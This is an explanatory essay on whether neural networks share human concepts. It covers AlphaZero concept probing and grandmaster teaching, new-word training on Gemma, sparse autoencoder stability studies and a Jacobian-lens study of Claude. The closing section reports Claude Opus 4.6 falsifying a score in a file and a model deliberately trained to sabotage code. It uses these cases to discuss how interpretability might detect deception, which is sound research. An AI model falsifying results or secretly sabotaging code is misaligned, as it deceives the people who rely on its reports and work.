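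Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between different versions of AlphaZero before he saw these measurements. He thought the version at 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, while the version at 32,000 valued them well. He thought the main improvement after that was in king safety.

Human records can't explain this agreement, so it is better evidence for shared concepts than the similarity between networks trained on internet data. But people invented chess, and AlphaZero received some of their concepts along with the rules. For example, it had to discover that an exposed king is a weakness, but not that there are different kinds of piece, because its input lists pawns, knights and the other pieces separately.

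AlphaZero's openings also developed differently from those of human players. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed them down. Separate training runs could end with preferences for different moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly preferred one reply for Black, and the other two strongly preferred another. According to chess theory, these replies are about equally good, so there was little in the game to make the runs agree.

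### Where the match was poor

The probes did relatively badly on Stockfish's formula for threats and scored close to zero on a few concepts, many of which involved pawns. For threats and material imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a non-linear form. The probes' limits may also explain some of the low scores. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so information about them may be spread across more of the network's activity than these probes could use.

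Some of the errors arose because Stockfish and AlphaZero search differently and so put different information into their scores. In 12 positions, a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to allow for the rest of the exchange.

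Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". That may be right, but the deeper layers could also encode human concepts in a form the probes missed. Linear probes for black and white Othello discs failed on a network that represented the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

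McGrath and colleagues warn that a successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies a concept. They didn't test whether changing the network's activity would change its moves.

### Finding a concept that nobody can label

Researchers can't train an ordinary probe for a concept that people lack, because nobody can label the examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used AlphaZero's search instead. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. If there is a reason for the preference, some concept may be more strongly present along the preferred line. The researchers therefore looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfies

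v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a rejected one. The inequality is reversed if the plan works by avoiding something. Their program finds the direction that meets these conditions with the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs. This usually leaves most weights at zero.

Suppose a layer had only three units. After the first move, their activity is (3, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one. After the second move, it is (4, 2, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) on the rejected one. The first unit is more active on the preferred line both times, so a direction that uses only that unit distinguishes the two lines. With thousands of units, many directions would fit a single pair of lines by chance. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the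 preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points.

They also wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, so they took two versions of it that were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale. At that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. They searched for concepts in positions where the two versions preferred different moves.

### Two filters

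The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each candidate direction, Schut and colleagues found more positions, which they called prototypes, where the preferred line satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

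Any student might improve by imitating a stronger player, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. In the researchers' examples, a student that studied a small set of prototypes improved as much as AlphaZero had in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, studying prototypes also helped more than studying random positions when the test used random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, besides illustrating a particular concept.

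The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each candidate from the same number of directions from either set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a candidate only if this was positive for every number of directions they used. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 in every 1,000.

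This is a limited test of what people know. It measures human games by their effect on AlphaZero's network, so it could miss an idea that grandmasters understand but that rarely comes up in games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate concepts may be closely related to familiar ideas, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage. They think a concept can still be new if it applies those ideas in positions where players wouldn't normally consider them.

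The teachability filter affects the conclusions more. It probably removed many useless directions, such as ones that fitted only one position, but it would also reject a real concept that a student couldn't learn from a few examples. The most alien concepts in the network might be of this kind. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much. The students were also earlier versions of the same network, so a concept that was easy for them could still be hard for a person.

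### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first chose moves in unfamiliar positions. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but no explanation and no labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

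| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5. Black then pushes a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone there directly, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

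That pawn makes White's next idea possible. Black castles, and after some captures in the centre White's queen is on d4. Black moves a knight to g4, leaving the queen under attack from a bishop. White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for two pieces worth six together. White would be losing without the pawn on h6, but that pawn leaves Black's king exposed and gives White the better position.

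Human players know about queen sacrifices and know that provoking a pawn move can be useful. Surprisingly, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move to prepare a queen sacrifice, and it gives up the queen for a long-term advantage instead of an immediate attack. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the plan behind it "not natural". This player found none of the four moves for the concept before studying and two afterwards.

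### A concept or better moves?

Eleven more correct answers is a small improvement to draw conclusions from. The players' scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes would have been about 5%. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12. But for changes in this pattern that add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

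The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Some of the student networks studied random positions, but none of the grandmasters did, so we can compare the players only with their own earlier scores. They may have just learned that the answers in this experiment tended to be strange, and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with world champions, who routinely search for moves that aren't obvious. To test it, a second group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero moves that had nothing to do with the concepts in the final test. If that group had improved as much, learning the concepts would not explain the grandmasters' improvement.

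Even a real improvement wouldn't show that a player had acquired AlphaZero's concept. The bishop move and the queen move have no obvious connection, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may be unclear why they are examples of one concept. A player might learn a few useful tricks from such puzzles without seeing what AlphaZero's network treats as similar. Researchers could test for this by mixing new positions from several concepts and asking players to sort them. If the players' groups matched the directions in the network, that would be much better evidence of a shared concept than finding the right moves.

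### Inventing words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody had words for what the puzzles had in common. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating such words. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when they seem to share a concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would remind researchers that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

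The researchers tested the idea on Gemma, one of Google's language models. They added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary, encoded as its own list of numbers, and put the word into ordinary prompts. Each prompt came with a better and a worse response, and training adjusted only the new word's numbers to make the better response more likely. Because the rest of the model didn't change, it behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

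In two of the experiments, people's concepts were the ones to be taught:

- **Length.** The researchers asked for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. On the test prompts, Gemma never managed this when the prompt said "ensure". With the new word in place of "ensure", it succeeded much more often.
- **Variety.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Truly random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. A word trained to ask for responses unlike earlier ones made the guesses much more varied.

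These results show that one new word can change how a model behaves, but they provide little evidence about alien concepts, because people already understand length and variety.

The third experiment was about a concept of Gemma's own. The researchers had Gemma write several responses to each prompt and score them, then trained a new word, "good-to-Gemma", to favour the highest-scoring responses. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good-to-Gemma, they got one in effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good-to-Gemma, the model refused on the grounds that dangerous ingredients could cause harm. Refusals were often among the responses that Gemma scored lowest, and the training had never paired the new word with "not". Over 50 samples of each kind, the average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference, though Gemma gave most responses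 a 4.

One objection is that ordinary language is enough, because people can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but ask us to imagine describing a house every time we wanted to mention one. Without the word "house", we also couldn't form words such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words are inadequate for understanding AI. The researchers described what they had learned about good-to-Gemma in plain English.

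Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines are better than people at a task, since people can't yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack. AlphaZero partly fits both views. It learned the value of the pieces and the importance of king safety early in training, and later found moves that world champions missed.

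People can also have a word for a concept without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and say that a new word will work only if the concept is just beyond what people already grasp. Schut and colleagues chose world champions for the same reason. New words therefore don't remove the limit that the teachability filter set. A word can still be useful before anyone understands the concept, as the name of a disease helps doctors collect cases before they know its cause. Hewitt and colleagues tested good-to-Gemma only on the model. To show that people understood it, researchers would have to check whether people could predict Gemma's scores for new responses, much as the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

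## Features in language models: whether the named concepts are really there

Hewitt and colleagues invented a word for one of Gemma's concepts. Other researchers try to list thousands of a language model's concepts at once and name each in ordinary English. They have reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for desperation and for a model's awareness that someone is testing it. If such names are right, people could check whether a model is deceiving them by looking for an active "deception" feature. But people name a feature by looking at examples and deciding what they have in common, and they may see a pattern that isn't in the model's activity.

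### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model is usually hard to name because it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept a direction that involves many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find those directions:

1. It receives the activity, h, of one layer while the language model reads a token (a word or part of a word).
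2. Its encoder calculates a strength for each feature in a large set, called the dictionary, and sets most of the strengths to zero.
3. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. This gives a rebuilt version of the activity, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

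The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and rebuilt activity, summed over all units. The second is the sparsity term, which penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A newer type, called TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose a layer has only two units, and the words "blue square" produce the activity (1, 1). One dictionary has a feature for blue, (1, 0), and another for square, (0, 1). It rebuilds the activity exactly by using both at strength 1, so with λ = 0.1 the total is 0.2. A second dictionary has a single feature for blue squares, (0.71, 0.71), which rebuilds the activity at strength 1.41, for a total of 0.14. Training therefore favours the "blue square" feature, even if the language model treats colour and shape separately.

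To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages in which it is strongest and ask a language model what they have in common. They then give a model the label with some new passages and score the label by how well the model predicts where the feature is active. To test whether the model the feature came from uses it, they change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes as the label suggests.

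### Different runs and different sizes

If the features belong to the language model, two autoencoders trained on the same activity should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using Pythia, a small language model with 160 million weights. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

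They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the features passed. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with dictionaries of 131,000 features. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

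A feature can have a clear and accurate label and still be absent from the next run. One feature that didn't recur responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoencoders find a "canonical" set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of features that don't divide into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the smaller autoencoder then rebuilt GPT-2's activity better, the feature had added information that the smaller dictionary lacked.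 For example, the dictionary of 768 features was incomplete because it had nothing like the feature for the phrase "make sure" found in the dictionary of 1,536.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features divide further by training another autoencoder on the feature directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. When they gave a language model the labels of such parts and asked which of five features they came from, the model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

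This is good evidence against a single correct list of features, but weaker evidence against a real concept of Einstein, since people's concept of him is also connected with science and Germany. The parts also accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so they may leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. As with Jones's and Brown's patterns, a coarse dictionary and a fine one can both describe something real.

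### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

A more worrying possibility is that the labelling procedure would find concepts in anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which left the models unable to predict text. The researchers trained autoencoders on the random models' activity, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels in the usual way.

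In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. The procedure can still produce scores close to guessing, as it did when the researchers gave the trained model a new random input for every token, so that even a repeated word had a different input each time.

The features of the random networks had accurate labels because similar inputs still produce similar activity, as in Usama and Chang's untrained models. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that is active whenever the word "often" appears. "Active on the word 'often'" is then a correct label, but the pattern comes from the text. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in the random networks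 remained specific to one or a few words.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they gave the features random directions and never changed them. In another, each direction could move only slightly from its random start, to a cosine of no less than 0.8. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values. They then compared these restricted versions with ordinary autoencoders:

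| Test | Restricted versions | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a given concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact in the output without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that the standard tests are too easy, but the restricted autoencoders were not entirely random, because one half of each could still learn. For example, an encoder can learn to activate a feature on passages about sport, whatever direction the decoder gives that feature. A cosine of 0.8 also allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept that was initially perpendicular to it.

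Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some features were common while others were very rare. Four types of autoencoder each rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well and still miss most of the features that produced it, especially rare ones.

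### Different axes in the same space

A good reply to some of this evidence is that two sets of features can differ by the 0.7 rule and still carry the same information. Suppose one person describes positions in a cube-shaped room by length, width and height, while another uses tilted axes, one of which runs from one corner to the opposite one. That diagonal has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the first person's axes, so the rule would count it as a new feature, although both people are describing the same room and either could translate the other's measurements.

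In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starts. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% in no more than 5%.

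Although features in the second group rarely recurred individually, together they occupied much the same part of the space in every run. The main directions that described these features in one dictionary also described their counterparts in the others well. Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial dataset in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time but divided up the plane differently in each run. This shows that sharing a plane can make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

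The researchers also compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing stable features still did much more damage to the rebuilt activity and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. So the features that recur tend to be more meaningful and to matter more to the model's predictions.

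Repeating the autoencoder training also distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred from run to run, although many of the features still had labels that scored well.

Better dictionaries can reduce this instability. The researchers pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to start a new autoencoder. After a little more training, it rebuilt the activity about as well as an ordinary one. Older autoencoders that use the sparsity penalty are also very stable, with fewer than 1% unstable features, but they rebuild less of the activity. More training alone wasn't enough, since about 8% of the features in the main set-up were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

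Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features from different networks match closely, which would also be surprising if the features came only from the autoencoders' random initialization.

### Which changes leave a concept the same

Whether two autoencoders with different axes have found the same concepts depends on what "the same" means. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim such as "the model represents deception as a direction" is incomplete until researchers say which transformations leave the concept unchanged, what kind of object it is, how they found it and what they claim about it.

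Some transformations change a network's activity but not its output. A transformer multiplies each number in a list called a query by the matching number in a list called a key, then adds up the products. The query (2, 3) and the key (1, 1) give 5. If we multiply the first number in every key by 10 and divide the first number in every query by 10, they become (0.2, 3) and (10, 1), which still give 5, so the network behaves exactly as before. But two keys that were perpendicular, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. A researcher who used the angle between keys to judge whether two concepts are related would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that calculate the same thing. This change doesn't affect the activity at other places in a transformer, so researchers who make claims about angles need to say where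 they measured them.

Yao and colleagues also point out that a direction for reading a concept is a different kind of thing from a direction for changing it. Suppose we rescale a layer so that its first unit's values are ten times larger. Adding (1, 1) to the old activity has the same effect as adding (10, 1) to the new activity, but a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. So a probe that detects deception doesn't necessarily give the direction that would make a model more deceptive.

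This helps to settle what the autoencoder studies disagree about. If a concept is a single direction, and only its position in the list of features can vary, then an autoencoder whose features don't recur has failed to find the concept. If a concept can be a whole region of the space, and any set of axes describes that region equally well, then many of Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features represent the same concept. Neither definition is wrong, but anyone who says that a model "has" a feature needs to choose one. Yao and colleagues add that an angle or distance found in one trained network should also appear in other training runs before anyone treats it as more than a fact about that network.

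### Concepts a model can put into words

Another way to avoid reading concepts into a model is to let its own vocabulary supply the labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activity at position t′) / ∂(activity in this layer at position t)

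∂ stands for a very small change, so J measures how the activity in the last layer responds to a slight change in an earlier one. The average covers 1,000 prompts and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final activity into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging matters because a direction that leads to the word "spider" by accident in one sentence is unlikely to do so across many different texts.

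Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Only a few of its directions are strongly active at a time, and the researchers use the name "J-space" for the activity that a small number of them can make up. To test whether the model uses this activity, they swapped one word's pattern for another's. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research by the company that makes the Claude models, reports these results:

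| What Claude had to do | Pattern swapped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silently choose a sport, then name it | soccer → rugby | "rugby" instead of "soccer" |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider → ant | 6 instead of 8 |
| Give the capital, language, continent and currency of France | France → China | Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish → French | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
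| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish → French | no change: fluent Spanish |

The France test is the most convincing. The researchers made the same swap each time, and four different answers changed to fit China. A direction that merely disturbed the model would be very unlikely to do this.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether a text was positive or negative, and found facts in passages about as well as before. But it could solve almost no problems that needed several steps, and its summaries and rhyming poems were worse than those of a much smaller model.

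Anthropic was studying its own models, but it has released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an "imperfect tool". In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable.

### Vocabulary or working ontology?

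A language model has to use human words, because it learned to predict human text. It could still do most of its calculation using other concepts and translate the result into words at the end. It would then share our vocabulary without sharing most of the concepts behind it.

Replacing the model's internal pattern for "spider" changed the number it gave in answer to a question about legs, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. So at least in problems with several steps, some human concepts are part of the model's calculation.

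However, a method that looks for words will find only concepts that have words. In the Spanish passage, it missed something in Claude's activity, other than the pattern linked to the word "Spanish", that kept the text in Spanish after the swap. This might be a second representation of the same concept in a form the lens can't read, or many habits about endings and word order that together produce Spanish, with no single part that stands for the language. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

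Some of the remaining activity may follow categories that people can describe but seldom think about, such as the number of characters in a line of text, which other researchers have found in language models. Other categories may group things differently from ours. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) looked for such categories in two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity like a person, a place or a date. The probe could divide the "yes" cases into up to 32 classes, which the researchers did not define in advance.

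The probe formed a clear class for people with ELMo, but with BERT it grouped people with countries and nationalities, though it did separate out dates. With both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words such as "first" and "second", apart from larger numbers. A standard probe trained on the human labels recovered most of them from BERT, so it would not have revealed that the most natural grouping was different. Finding a human category with a probe therefore isn't enough to show that the model sorts things by it. Both models are very small by current standards, and today's models may group things differently.

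### What would make a feature real

Dennett's test is whether a pattern shortens the description of some data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' set-up, GPT-2's activity for one token is a list of 768 numbers, which takes 6,144 bits to send at 8 bits each. Specifying which 64 of the 16,384 features are active takes about 600 bits, and giving their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 512. The total is about 1,100 bits, but the autoencoder rebuilds only 89% of the variation.

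Describing the activity exactly also requires sending the errors. If the numbers and the errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are spread evenly, each error takes about 1.6 fewer bits than the original number, which saves about 1,200 bits in total. By this rough estimate, the features save barely more bits than it takes to describe them. They save much more if an inexact description is enough, as Dennett allowed, and the effect on the model's predictions is a reasonable way to decide which details matter.

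Compression also can't show where a pattern came from. Heap and colleagues' autoencoders often rebuilt the activity of random networks about as well as that of trained ones. The features found in the random networks therefore described real patterns too, but the networks hadn't learned them. A feature needs to pass two more tests before we can say that the model has the concept named in its label.

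A feature that captures its named concept should support predictions about new inputs beyond what the words alone reveal. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should be active when a text describes a red suspension bridge in San Francisco without naming it, and inactive when "golden" and "gate" appear in a text about a garden. The feature should also reappear when someone repeats the training, at least as part of the same region of the space.

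Changing the feature should also alter the output in the way its label predicts, and more reliably than an equally strong change in another direction. This comparison is necessary because Korznikov and colleagues' restricted autoencoders did as well as ordinary ones at changing single facts. The swap from France to China passes this test for those four questions. Explaining how Claude continues a Spanish passage would need a different feature.

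The concept of deception is harder to test for than the concept of a bridge or a country. Anthropic reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score in a file, the pattern for "manipulation" was active. The model may have represented its own action as manipulation, or only represented that a reader would find its text manipulative. The two reporters in the SmartVault differ in the same way. In a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage code, patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active on ordinary coding requests, and they were absent from the unmodified model. This is better evidence because nothing in those requests was about fraud.

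Researchers could test cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions. A model that honestly helps someone write a novel about a swindler produces a lot of deceptive text without deceiving anyone. A model that gives a false figure in a dull report may deceive someone without using any suspicious words. If a feature was active only in the second case, and removing it made the model give the true figure, it would deserve to be called a deception feature.
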